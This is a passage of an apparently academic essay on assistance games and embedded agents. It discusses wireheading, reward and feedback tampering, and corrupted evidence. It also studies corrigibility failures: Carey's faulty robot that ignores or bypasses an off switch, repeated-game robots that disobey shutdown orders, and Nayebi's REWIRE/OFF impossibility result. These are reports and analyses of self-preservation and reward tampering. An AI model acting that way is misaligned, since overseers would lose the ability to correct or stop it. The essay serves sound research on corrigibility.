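A more serious difficulty is that the argument works only if the robot knows that a forged answer is forged. To know this, the robot must treat the channel between itself and Harriet as a part of the world that can break. But in the standard definition of an assistance game, the robot observes the human's action without error. A robot that reasons strictly by that definition has no hypothesis under which the "yes" is forged. It would have no special reason to forge the answer, but it would believe a forged answer if one occurred. Russell's argument therefore works for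 a robot that is somewhat less Cartesian than the one in the standard definition.

The designer has to supply the missing hypothesis because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the robot never observes the true reward and so can't learn from experience how well people's behaviour reflects it. The designer must specify in advance how likely each human action is for each value of $\theta$. A common choice is to assume that the human usually picks the better action. This assumption allows for honest mistakes, but data that the robot has tampered with may not resemble the behaviour of anyone pursuing a goal.

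### A room with a faulty camera

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a disagreement among researchers about whether a robot in an assistance game can wirehead. Some held that it can't, because it uses its observations only as evidence and has no incentive to corrupt them. Others held that it is as vulnerable as any reinforcement learner, since it too depends on its sensors. The paper constructs a small game in which the robot does end up wireheaded.

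The original has two abstract states, which we can picture as an office and a basement. At each step the robot can take Harriet to the office, take her to the basement, or wait and let her choose. In the office, both of her choices have the same effect and so reveal nothing. In the basement she can try to leave or try to stay. The robot's camera there always shows her trying to stay, yet half the time she ends up in the office. The robot considers two explanations:

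| | The camera is faulty | The camera works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Room Harriet prefers | Office | Basement |
| What she does in the basement | Tries to leave, and succeeds half the time | Tries to stay, and succeeds half the time |
| What the robot sees her do | Try to stay | Try to stay |
| How often she ends up in the office | Half the time | Half the time |

The last two rows are identical, so the robot cannot learn from watching whether the camera works. Suppose it starts out thinking that the camera is nine times as likely to work as to be faulty. Bayes's rule multiplies these odds by the ratio of the probabilities of each observation under the two explanations. That ratio is always 1, so after a thousand observations the odds are still nine to one. The robot takes Harriet to the basement and keeps her there for the rest of the game. If the camera is faulty, this is the room she was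 trying to leave.

If one camera in ten is faulty, the robot's policy is right nine times in ten, and no policy could do better on the same evidence. The robot also didn't go to the basement because the camera there was faulty. The example is therefore consistent with Russell's claim about incentives, but it refutes the stronger claim that a robot with no incentive to corrupt its evidence will stay out of states where the evidence is corrupt. A robot that can choose among many rooms will tend to settle in the one that looks best, and rooms whose faulty cameras make them look better than they are will be overrepresented among those. A robot with accurate beliefs about how often cameras fail would allow for this, but one that underestimates the failure rate would be drawn to such rooms even with no incentive to seek out faulty cameras.

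The robot can take Harriet from the office to the basement, but she can't make that move herself, so she never gets to show her preference in front of a working camera. Letting her make that move would repair this particular game. But the problem can arise even if the robot can't take her downstairs. They could wander into the basement by chance, and the robot would only need to be able to keep her there. The problem is that the robot can get evidence about the basement only when it is there.

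Another fair objection is that the example depends on a plain error of perception. A robot that always perceived Harriet correctly would learn the right answer given enough varied evidence, provided she always acted on her preferences. The game's definition roughly assumes both conditions. The error is plausible, though, since small deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network misread it. Even with a working camera, Harriet's behaviour would mislead the robot in much the same way if she had been drugged or deceived in the basement.

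According to the 2017 paper, such a trap for an assistance robot has to be considerably more contrived than one for a reinforcement learner, so the assistance robot may be less vulnerable. The paper also proves a less encouraging general result about treating reward signals as evidence. Suppose an agent wants only the true reward and can visit any of 100 states, with true rewards between 0.01 and 1. If two of the states can report false rewards and the agent can't find out which, then in the worst case it settles permanently in a state worth 0.01 while another is worth 1. A less ambitious agent does better in the worst case. If it picks at random among the states that look good, and one state in a thousand is corrupt, its average loss is at most about 0.06.

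More points of view would also help. If at most $q$ states give false evidence, an agent can learn the true reward of every state as long as it can judge each one either from a state it knows to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. With one faulty state, three views are enough, because at least two will be accurate and agree. An assistance robot often fails to meet this condition, since a person's action mainly reveals the value of states that the person could soon reach. Stories and careful human evaluations can provide evidence about a basement from anywhere, so the paper recommends combining several sources of evidence.

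The limit on $q$ is the weak point of this remedy for an embedded robot. A broken camera corrupts the view from one room, but a fault in the software that interprets all the cameras corrupts every view at once, and the false reports then agree with one another. Without some limit on corruption, no agent can distinguish a world where nothing is corrupt from one where everything is consistently corrupt.

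### The easy problem and the hard problem

Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* divides wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is that an agent that tries to predict and maximise the reward it will receive has a reason to hack whatever system delivers the reward. The solution is for the agent to evaluate plans with its current utility function, instead of predicting what that function will output later. The function can include uncertainty about what a human wants, and Demski counts the assistance game as a solution of this type. The hard problem is that the agent can still usually manipulate whatever defines how much the human likes a plan.

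Everitt and colleagues make a matching distinction between tampering with a reward function and tampering with feedback, the process that trains or updates the reward function. A robot that overwrites its reward with a large number tampers with the reward function. A robot that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer tampers with feedback if it works out how to send itself an update of its own design. They treat false information about the state of the world as a further problem, because even a correct reward function produces the wrong reward if its inputs are wrong. Demski gives the example of a bridge-building machine that plays a video of a finished bridge in front of its own camera.

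The assistance game completely solves the easy problem because it contains no reward signal for the robot to overwrite. It protects against feedback tampering only to the extent that the robot correctly models where the feedback comes from.

*Value learners & wireheading* offers a useful test, which is whether the AI would gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. The robot in an assistance game would not. Chance fixes $\theta$ before the first move, so the button can't change what Harriet wants, and a rewritten Harriet would no longer provide evidence of it. But like the robot's program, $\theta$ is safe because the game's definition puts it outside the state, where no action can change it. A real person's preferences are in a brain, which a robot can affect. If the designer takes $\theta$ to mean whatever Harriet would endorse after the button press, the robot may gain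 by pressing it. If $\theta$ means what she wanted beforehand, the robot doesn't gain by pressing the button, but it will also disregard every genuine change of mind.

Another approach is to make the robot reason as though it had no influence over its feedback. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests a value learner whose model leaves out how its actions could affect later updates, and acknowledges that this is a strange kind of doublethink. Everitt and colleagues analyse a more developed version, in which the agent pursues the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. On the grid, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. The agent works out that the user would then have asked for diamonds, so it collects them. It can learn from experience how people give feedback, so nobody has to specify that in advance. But imagining this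 alternative history can take a lot of computation, and the agent may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the safe policy.

### Messages and what they refer to

No observation could tell the two explanations of the faulty camera apart. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an idealised agent faces this kind of ambiguity whenever it learns its goal from observations. Suppose people send the agent a large reward to indicate that they like something about the world. The agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this. It would then have a reason to take over sending the reward.

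Demski finds the same ambiguity in a machine that learns from labelled examples what counts as building a bridge. The hypothesis that it should bring about situations that people label as bridge-building fits the examples at least as well as the intended hypothesis. Adding examples of cheating won't help, because both hypotheses predict every label that people actually give. Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds in which nobody is labelling anything. For that to work, the machine would have to explain its hypotheses in terms people can understand, which is also a hard problem.

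An assistance game has no reward message, but the human's behaviour plays a similar role. Suppose Harriet says yes to good hotels and no to bad ones. She may want to stay in good hotels, or she may just enjoy judging hotels correctly and not care what the robot books. In the second case, the robot should send her a stream of hotels to judge. The reward function can depend on the human's action, so $\theta$ could represent either preference. Watching her in other situations would rule out the second explanation, but there would still be others like it, because for any pattern of behaviour there is a reward function that rewards only behaving that way.

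The robot won't necessarily adopt the wrong hypothesis. A sensible prior gives very little weight to the idea that Harriet lives to judge hotels, and that may be enough. But because evidence can't settle the matter, avoiding the wrong hypothesis depends on the designer's choice of $\Theta$ and of the prior. Cohen and colleagues discuss several recent attempts to avoid the problem, including inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods from which assistance games grew, and they have concerns about all of them.

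### An agent that can rewire its reward

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves an impossibility result for agents whose reward is within their reach. The standard of safety is five criteria that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015: the agent should shut down when asked, have no incentive to prevent shutdown, have no incentive to cause it, build only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

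Nayebi considers decision problems with three features. An action called OFF ends everything and yields a reward of 0 from then on. An action called REWIRE replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. Catastrophic states, which humans regard as terrible, give the agent a slightly positive reward. Nayebi shows that, whatever the reward function, an agent that maximises its discounted sum will fail at least one of the five criteria in some such problem.

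Most of the proof is a comparison of totals. Let genuine rewards be at most 1, let the constant be 3, and let the discount factor be 0.9. An honest agent can then collect at most $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, while an agent that rewires collects 30. Switching off yields 0, so an agent that expects any positive reward from continuing will not choose it. For the catastrophic states, Nayebi places a valuable resource where the agent can reach it only by passing through one of them. (The agent would take that path only if REWIRE were out of reach, since the resource pays half as much.)

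This is the easy problem in a strong form. The agent counts the rewired number as its reward, so no choice of reward function can prevent the problem. A robot in an assistance game doesn't count such a number as its reward. If someone added a REWIRE action that overwrote a number stored in the world, the robot would gain nothing by taking it, because $\theta$ would stay the same. The argument about OFF doesn't directly apply to the robot either, because Nayebi's agent already has a reward function and isn't learning one from Harriet. The result does apply to a system that its makers intended as an assistance robot but that maximises a stored estimate of reward.

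Nayebi's remedy is to give the agent five separate objectives, in order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights that fall steeply enough that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait. In a one-round off-switch game, a policy that sometimes acts without approval can always do better by waiting instead, so the best policy always waits. Unlike Russell's robot, the agent waits however confident it is and however often the human errs. The drawback is that deference is built in by the designer and no longer follows from the wish to help, so the agent would also wait for approval from the toddler in the self-driving car.

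The remedy also restores the boundary that the impossibility result removed. The agent still maximises a weighted sum, and it would have the same reason as before to replace that sum with a large constant if it could. In the safety theorems it cannot, because every objective is computed from the history of play by a rule that no move can change. In practice, Nayebi proposes hard-wiring the objectives and having every successor inherit them, but acknowledges that an attacker could still overwrite them. No general procedure can decide whether an agent produced by such an attack will ever misbehave, although checks over a limited number of steps remain feasible.

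The multi-round version of the theorem allows for errors in the agent's learned objectives and in its planning, and bounds the probability of a violation in proportion to those errors. Larger weights alone can't satisfy its demanding conditions if the discount factor is one half or more, so Nayebi turns to limiting the size of the rewards. Most long-term planning needs a discount factor in that range, because at one half, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of its size.

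### Movable and partial boundaries

Nobody has a workable theory of an agent with no boundary, so some researchers have tried relaxing the boundary gradually. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) diagram everything that leads from an agent's action to its reward. They call an agent dualistic if its actions can directly affect only the state of the world, and partially embedded if its actions can also directly affect anything else in the diagram. They list six such things: the reward signal, the function that computes it, the observations, the process that generates them, the agent's beliefs, and the procedure that updates those beliefs.

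The source of an agent's reward determines which of these it has reason to tamper with. A cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no dirt can earn the reward by closing its eyes. If the reward depends on what the robot believes, closing its eyes achieves nothing, but it might edit the part of its memory that stores the belief. In an assistance game the reward depends on the true state and on $\theta$, so the robot can't raise it just by tampering with one of the six. It gains by changing its sensors or beliefs only if the change makes them more accurate. The definition in Majha and colleagues would still count such a change as wireheading, and they acknowledge that it may include some desirable behaviour, such as an agent improving how it gathers data.

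They also tested four of the six routes in simulation, using an approximation of AIXI on grids from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20 squares. Stepping on a special tile gave the agent control of its reward signal, its reward function, its observations, or the process that generates them. In the reward-signal version, the tile set every later reward to about $10^{16}$. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the tile, while agents with less computing power sometimes did not. Since the experimenters put the tile there, the results confirm the logic of the diagrams but provide little evidence about how often real systems would find such a shortcut. The approach usefully breaks "the robot is outside the world" into separate claims that a designer can check one by one. However, the diagram still assumes an objective fact about what counts as an action or an observation.

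*Cartesian Frames* (2021) drops that assumption. A frame consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a rule that assigns a possible world to each pair of options. The same collection of possible worlds can have many frames, depending on which part of the world we treat as the agent. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) describes this as a dualistic way of dividing up the world, even though the agent is still embedded in it.

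In this example, Harriet is the agent and the robot is part of her environment. She can press the off switch or not, and the robot can leave the switch alone or cut its wire. The table shows whether the robot ends up on or off.

| | Robot leaves the switch alone | Robot cuts the wire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harriet presses | Off | On |
| Harriet does not press | On | On |

In the language of frames, Harriet can ensure an outcome if one of her options produces it whatever the environment does. She can ensure that the robot stays on, by not pressing, but she can't ensure that it goes off. An operation called Assume restricts the environment to some of its options. If we assume that the robot leaves the switch alone, only the first column remains, and Harriet can ensure either outcome. If we instead treat the robot as the agent and Harriet as part of its environment, the same restriction is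 an operation called Commit, in which an agent gives up some of its own options.

A frame thus separates the control Harriet has whatever the robot does from the control that depends on the robot's restraint. It contains no rewards, beliefs or probabilities, so it can't show whether the robot will leave the wire alone. Showing that requires an argument about incentives, such as the off-switch theorem, and the argument has to cover every column in which the switch fails, including any that the modeler overlooked.

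## When the robot's model of the game is wrong

A physical robot works out its policy from a stored description of the assistance game. This description is separate from the game that Harriet and the robot are actually playing, which includes her actual preferences and the actual consequences of each move. A person or a training process produced the description and may have got it wrong. The standard definition uses a single list of ingredients $M$ for both the game and the description, so the proofs don't distinguish between them.

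The robot picks the policy with the highest expected reward in its description of the game, $\hat{M}$, but Harriet gets whatever that policy earns in the actual game, $M$. The off-switch theorem compares expectations that the robot computes in $\hat{M}$, so it guarantees nothing about Harriet's actual reward unless $\hat{M}$ matches $M$.

The description also has to include the right policy for Harriet, since the same action can mean different things under different policies. In the model Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use, Harriet can work out what the robot believes, and she has a reason to, since its belief affects what it does next. If $\hat{M}$ is wrong, the robot can therefore misread Harriet, and Harriet can misjudge what the robot has understood.

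### Hypotheses that leave out the truth

Bayesian learning relies on realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, because Bayes's rule only reweights those hypotheses and cannot raise a probability that starts at zero.

Giving the true hypothesis a very small prior probability does much less harm than giving it none. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) cites a standard result that bounds a Bayesian learner's total prediction error in proportion to $\log(1/w)$, where $w$ is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. Lowering $w$ from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the bound. At $w = 0$ there is no bound. A designer can therefore set the priors roughly, but can't safely leave out the true hypothesis.

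Some results don't require a prior over preferences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead measure success by regret, which is how far the players fall short of a benchmark policy. But every preference must still belong to the known set $\Theta$.

An embedded robot can't count on realizability, for two reasons. First, the robot is much smaller than the world it has to model. A short program can describe a very large world, so the description might fit in the robot's memory. But to get predictions, the robot would have to run the program, and it can't simulate in full detail a world that contains its own hardware and much else. It has to use simplified hypotheses, which are strictly speaking false. Second, the robot is part of what it is trying to predict. What happens next depends on the robot's actions, which depend on its beliefs, so a true hypothesis about the world would have to include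 a correct account of the robot's own reasoning.

False hypotheses are often good enough, just as people can find the station with a street map that is wrong in many ways. Whether they are good enough for a robot depends on what it learns from evidence that none of them fits.

### Learning that twelve cents is twenty-five

Russell works through such a case on page 201 of *Human Compatible*. A paperclip is worth 12¢ to Harriet and a staple 88¢. The robot is certain from the start that a paperclip is worth between 25¢ and 75¢, and that the two values add up to $1. As evidence arrives, the robot becomes certain that a paperclip is worth 25¢, the closest value to 12¢ that it considers possible.

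An endnote explains how this happens. The robot offers Harriet four paperclips for one staple, and she sensibly refuses, because she would be giving up 88¢ to get 48¢. But her refusal would be a mistake at every paperclip value the robot considers possible. If a paperclip were worth 25¢, she would lose 25¢ by keeping a 75¢ staple instead of taking a dollar's worth of paperclips. If it were worth 30¢, she would lose 50¢. The robot assumes that people make large mistakes less often than small ones, so it takes the refusal as evidence for 25¢.

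Suppose the robot expects Harriet to choose wrongly half the time when nothing is at stake, and that every further 25¢ at stake halves the chance of a mistake. Then she refuses with probability 1/4 if a paperclip is worth 25¢, and 1/8 if it is worth 30¢. Ten refusals in a row multiply the odds of 25¢ against 30¢ by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, so the robot grows more certain that a paperclip is worth 25¢, even though ten refusals would then have a chance of only about one in a million. They would have a chance of about one in six under the true value of 12¢, but the robot never considers that value because it isn't on its list.

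This matters for deference because a robot that is certain of Harriet's preferences gains nothing by asking her. Russell agrees that a robot will stop deferring once it has learned enough. This is harmless if the robot gave her true preferences some probability at the start, because it ends up doing what she would have chosen anyway. If it ruled them out, it ends up with a fixed and wrong objective, like the old kind of machine. Russell remarks that this is not dire when the preferences are about paperclips, but the same error could concern how a seriously ill Harriet weighs quality of life against length of life.

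Russell's remedy is never to rule out any logically possible preference. Harriet might hate staples and pay to get rid of them, so the robot should allow negative values. A normal distribution over the exchange rate does this because it gives some probability to every range of values, however extreme.

Harriet might value paperclips at 12¢ on weekdays and 80¢ at weekends. A robot that represents her preferences with a single number rules this out, even though no one decided that it should. Russell also imagines a robot that looks after the climate and has a long list of things Harriet might care about, such as sea level, temperature and rainfall. The list omits the colour of the sky, which she also cares about, so the robot will turn the sky orange if that slightly improves the rainfall.

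Russell suggests that such a robot should allow for an unlimited number of unknown attributes. If the attributes it knows can't explain Harriet's decisions, it could infer that something is missing and look for it. In 2019 Russell knew of no working robot of this kind. The idea is promising because a one-in-a-million run of events, such as the ten refusals, is a clear warning. To notice it, the robot must check its predictions against some absolute standard, as well as comparing its hypotheses with one another. The robot also gets this warning only if Harriet has made choices that involve the missing attribute. If she has never had to choose between a blue sky and better rainfall, her behaviour won't look odd to the robot until the sky has already turned orange.

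*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that the robot's model can be wrong even if it includes every attribute Harriet cares about. The robot is unsure which utility function Harriet has, but it assumes that some utility function can represent her values. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. If Berlin was right, no value of $\theta$ is the true one, and widening the prior over $\theta$ won't help. The paper grants that assistance games represent uncertainty better than other approaches. An approximate utility function might also work well enough for booking hotels, even if it failed for choices between liberty and equality.

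### A sign error

Russell's robot failed because it had a bad prior. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an error elsewhere in the robot's model of the game can cause the same failure, even when the prior over $\theta$ is exactly right.

Carey adapts a model by Smitha Milli and colleagues in which the human recommends an action at each step and the robot decides whether to take it. The human's parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky action that eventually yields

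$$2 - 52\,\theta$$

which is 2 if $\theta = 0$ and −50 if $\theta = 1$. In nine robots out of ten, this formula is stored correctly. The tenth has a sign error, so it calculates $2 + 52\,\theta$ and expects either 2 or 54. No robot knows that its formula could be wrong.

The faulty robot always takes the risky action, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. It is properly uncertain about $\theta$ and receives the human's advice perfectly, but neither changes its choice, since it calculates a higher reward for the risky action under both values of $\theta$. In one game in twenty, the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, so the human loses 50. This contributes $0.05 \times (-50) = -2.5$ to the expected reward. Even with perfect play, the other games contribute only $0.5 \times 2 + 0.45 \times 1 = 1.45$, so the total is at most −1.05.

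Carey then adds an off switch. After the robot has chosen the risky path but before the reward arrives, it passes through a "button state" in which the human can tell it to shut down, for a reward of 0. The faulty robot ignores the instruction. It assumes that the human recommends the best action except for a random choice less than 1 per cent of the time. According to its formula, shutting down is never the best action, so it can explain the instruction only as a random mistake. Russell's robot explained away Harriet's refusals the same way.

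Suppose instead that the designers hard-code the robot to shut down when told to. The human can now recommend the safe action first and then order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky path regardless. Working robots follow the advice and earn 1, while faulty robots shut down and earn 0, which gives $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. (A human who recommends the risky action when $\theta = 0$, and uses the switch only when $\theta = 1$, does better still and earns 1.45.)

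The hard-coded switch works only if the robot can't avoid it. In all of Carey's variations, the robot is hard-coded to obey but can reach the reward by a route that bypasses the button state. The table shows what happens in each variation.

| Designer's attempt | What the faulty robot does | Expected reward to the human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Bypasses the switch, in case the human presses it by mistake | Negative |
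| Give the robot a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does every working robot | 0 |
| Compensate the robot for the reward it loses by shutting down, when bypassing the switch costs a little | Goes through the button state and shuts down when told | 0.9 with a suitable strategy |
| Compensate it in the same way, when bypassing the switch gains a little | Bypasses the switch | Negative |

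The last two attempts apply utility indifference, a proposal by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong to make a robot neither seek nor avoid shutdown. Carey's version is brittle because a trivial gain or loss, such as finding another use for the switch's hardware, decides what the robot does. Designers could try to keep the robot exactly indifferent at all times, but then its preferences often wouldn't determine its actions. If it settled such ties in the human's favour, it would defer on every decision that affected the chance of a shutdown, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

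Milli and colleagues proved that a robot does no harm on average by departing from the human's advice if it has the correct posterior over $\theta$ (its belief about $\theta$ after taking the evidence into account). In Carey's game, the faulty robot starts with the correct prior but interprets the human's advice through the wrong reward function, so its posterior is wrong and more advice won't correct it.

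Another reason the off-switch theorem fails here is that the original game assumed an automatic veto, whereas Carey's robot receives the instruction and then decides whether to obey. The hard-coded switch restores the automatic veto.

Carey chose the numbers to make the point, and the result depends on them. With a loss of 50, the game without a switch has a negative value only if more than about 6 per cent of robots are faulty. But this threshold falls as the possible loss grows, and people want an off switch mainly for cases where the loss could be enormous. A sign error is also only one kind of fault. Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem and a wrong discount rate would cause related ones.

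Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard in which the robot obeys the human for a number of steps and checks how well its model predicts the human's recommendations. If the model predicts badly, the robot obeys from then on. This check would have caught Russell's robot, whose best hypothesis made Harriet's refusals look very improbable. Carey's counterexample is a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and stores both under one label. It watches the human repeatedly choose the good action, predicts the label perfectly every time, and concludes that its model is sound. It then takes over and performs the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot has learned to ignore shutdown instructions.

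The reliability of such a check is limited by the categories in which the robot records what it sees. Carey therefore wants the switch to be a small module that overrides the rest of the system, depends on as little of the robot as possible, and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, but did not construct one.

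### A hundred rounds instead of one

The description can also be wrong about the structure of the game. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, in turn repeats the off-switch game, lets the human make mistakes, and penalizes questions. As in Carey's model, the human can tell the robot to shut down but can't force it to.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds. The robot can perform action $a$, worth −1 each time, or action $b$, worth 1, but it doesn't know these values. In the first round it proposes $a$, and Harriet tells it to shut down. It correctly infers that $a$ isn't worth doing. In a one-round game it would shut down. With 99 rounds left, though, shutting down would prevent it from finding out whether $b$ is worth doing. The robot does better to do nothing that round and propose $b$ in the next one. If Harriet approves, it can perform $b$ in all 99 remaining rounds,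 for a total value of 99.

The robot has disobeyed an instruction to shut down, and if its description of the game is right, Harriet is better off for it. But people want an off switch for occasions when the description is wrong, and on those occasions the robot would reason in the same way.

The post repairs this version by giving Harriet a third reply, "wait", which means "don't do that, but stay on". Before, she had only "go ahead" and "shut down", so she couldn't reject $a$ without also ordering a shutdown. Now a Harriet who knows that $b$ is worth doing will say "wait". If she says "shut down" instead, the robot can infer that $b$ isn't worth doing either, and it has no reason to stay on.

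The extra reply changes what the robot can infer from "shut down", so the repair depends on the robot knowing how Harriet uses her three replies. Suppose she shouts "shut down" in alarm without having thought about $b$. A robot that assumes she considered everything will still obey, which loses at most 99, but a robot that thinks she often shouts before considering the alternatives has a reason to stay on.

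Human error is harder to repair. Suppose Harriet rejects every bad plan but also mistakenly rejects 10 per cent of good ones, and the robot is 95 per cent confident that its plan is good. After she tells it to shut down, Bayes's rule gives

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.1}{0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 1} \approx 0.66$$

so the robot still thinks that the plan is probably good. If a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, it should go ahead. The post argues that such errors become more common in a repeated game, because Harriet has to judge plans that cover many rounds and branch in many places. It suggests that she could approve only plans in which the robot asks again before every small step, since small steps are easier to judge.

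That makes the third problem worse. The number of questions grows with the number of rounds, and every question takes some of Harriet's time. The post gives the example of a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. A robot that takes the demands on her attention into account will sometimes act without asking.

The post's conclusion is fairly hopeful, since its disobedient robots mostly pause or wait for more information and are unlikely to do what Harriet rejected. The post suggests treating deference as a matter of degree and working out how much is enough to prevent catastrophe. This is reasonable for the repeated game, in which the robot sits out a round, but less reassuring when the human makes errors, because the best policy can then be to carry out the rejected plan.

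In the comments on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, one reader argued that it focused on the wrong assumption. In the reader's view, Harriet's mistakes cause little trouble if the robot knows exactly what kinds of mistakes she makes and hasn't ruled out her true preferences. The serious problem is a robot that is wrong about how her actions relate to her values. The reader also doubted that people can safely judge small steps, since nobody can tell whether sending a particular string of bits over the internet is harmless. Finally, the reader said assistance games provide only "object-level corrigibility", meaning that Harriet can correct the robot's beliefs about what she wants but not the model it uses to interpret her corrections.

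The authors agreed that a wrong model of the human is a severe problem. One of them said researchers could either build more accurate models of people or design robots that cope with inaccurate ones, for instance by staying uncertain between several models. The author preferred the second approach because no model of a person will ever be free of error. A robot with several models of Harriet is harder to fool than a robot with one, but its list of models can also leave out the correct one, as Russell's list of prices left out the correct price.

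The other author defended assistance games by arguing that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. This author illustrated Carey's point with a robot that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream. When you beg for chocolate, it concludes that you have a bias against admitting your plain tastes. The author saw assistance games and strict obedience as two extremes. The first tries to get people what they want, while the second tries never to do the wrong thing, even when the model is wrong. In practice people need some of each, and the author thought that no good theory yet combined them. Carey's small override module tries to combine them by letting the assistance game run everything except the switch.

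### Agents inside their own hypotheses

The second obstacle to realizability is that the robot is part of the world it is trying to predict. Better engineering might remove a sign error, but it can't by itself remove this obstacle. Theorists have studied the obstacle in idealised agents with unlimited computing power. These agents aren't too small to model their world, so any remaining failure must have another cause.

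AIXI, the idealised agent from the first section, considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below, even if the remaining error can't be computed. The weighted average of these environments can be approximated in the same way, so AIXI's predictions are no harder to compute than its hypotheses. Its choices are harder to compute, because AIXI must know which of two actions has the higher value, and two rising approximations may not settle that at any finite stage. AIXI's own behaviour therefore lies outside the class it can consider, and so does any environment that contains another AIXI.

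Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, the most direct way to treat AIXI as part of its world. Joint AIXI predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Its hypotheses are programs that generate the whole sequence of actions and observations. None of these programs generates the actions that joint AIXI really takes, so Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

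They then test the variant in about the simplest environment possible. The agent outputs a 0 or a 1, and the environment returns the same digit as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never properly learns this rule, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards falls towards zero. The ordinary AIXI predictor can't fail this way. The copying rule is one of its hypotheses, so the probability it gives to the correct rewards always stays above some fixed positive number. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis also gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the agent's actions, so a hypothesis that is right about the environment can lose weight because it was wrong about the agent.

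The predictor's probabilities add up to less than one because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them at every step so that they add up to one solves part of the problem, because the predictor then eventually learns every deterministic environment of this kind, whatever the actions. Whether this also works for environments that involve chance is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely. The negative result is also limited, because the sequences of actions that defeat the predictor are uncomputable and joint AIXI might never produce one. Nobody therefore knows whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments.

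Researchers at MIRI had already found a different solution in 2015. They proposed a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program queries the same oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering at random in some borderline cases. An AIXI whose hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle is no harder to compute than those hypotheses, so the worlds it considers can include other agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because an ordinary program can compute approximations that converge to the answers of a suitable oracle. The approach still assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power, which is a serious limitation.

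Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, go further and drop the separation between agent and environment from the agent's beliefs. Their agent has hypotheses about "universes". A universe $\lambda$ gives the probability of the agent's next action $a$ as well as the probability of what it perceives next, $e$. The agent updates its beliefs after both. If $h$ is the history so far and $\rho$ is the average prediction of all the universes, the two updates are

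$$w(\lambda \mid h a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)} \qquad\qquad w(\lambda \mid h a e) = w(\lambda \mid h a)\,\frac{\lambda(e \mid h a)}{\rho(e \mid h a)}$$

The first update lets the agent learn about the rest of the world from its own behaviour. Suppose Harriet has two assistants that run the same software, and neither knows whether the software is cautious. Each assistant asks before booking with probability 0.9 in the universe where the software is cautious, and 0.1 in the universe where it isn't. Both universes start with probability 1/2, so the first assistant expects the second to ask with probability 1/2. Once the first assistant has asked, the cautious universe has probability 0.9, and the probability that the second will ask rises to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. An agent that keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about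 the world would still put it at 1/2.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, its predictions about the world and its own actions converge to the truth, even if the world changes while the agent learns. But including the true universe is harder than it is for an ordinary learner, because that universe contains the agent, whose actions depend on its prior. If a designer notices that the true universe is missing and adds it to the hypotheses, the prior changes. The agent may then act differently, so the added universe may no longer be the true one.

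The list therefore has to be a fixed point, which means it must already include the agents that use it. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can provide such a list. They also construct an alternative called the reflective universal inductor, which can reason about universes where agents use that same predictor. Both lists include every computable universe. The constructions prove that an agent can consistently be part of its own hypotheses, so self-reference alone doesn't rule out realizability, but they don't solve the problem that the robot is smaller than the world it has to model.

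### A human who models the robot

An assistance game contains the same kind of loop. The robot interprets Harriet using a model of her policy, and her policy depends on how she expects the robot to interpret her. In the paperclip game, Russell breaks the loop by working out each player's best response to the other in turn until nothing changes. The process starts with a Harriet who simply makes whichever item is worth more, and it ends at the optimal pair of policies.

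The players' adjustments to each other stop quickly because the game is tiny and both players share an exact description of it. Meulemans and colleagues explain that the adjustments may not stop between two learners with broad sets of hypotheses. Adding the robot's policy to Harriet's list of hypotheses can change her best policy. Her new policy then has to go on the robot's list, which can change the robot's policy again.

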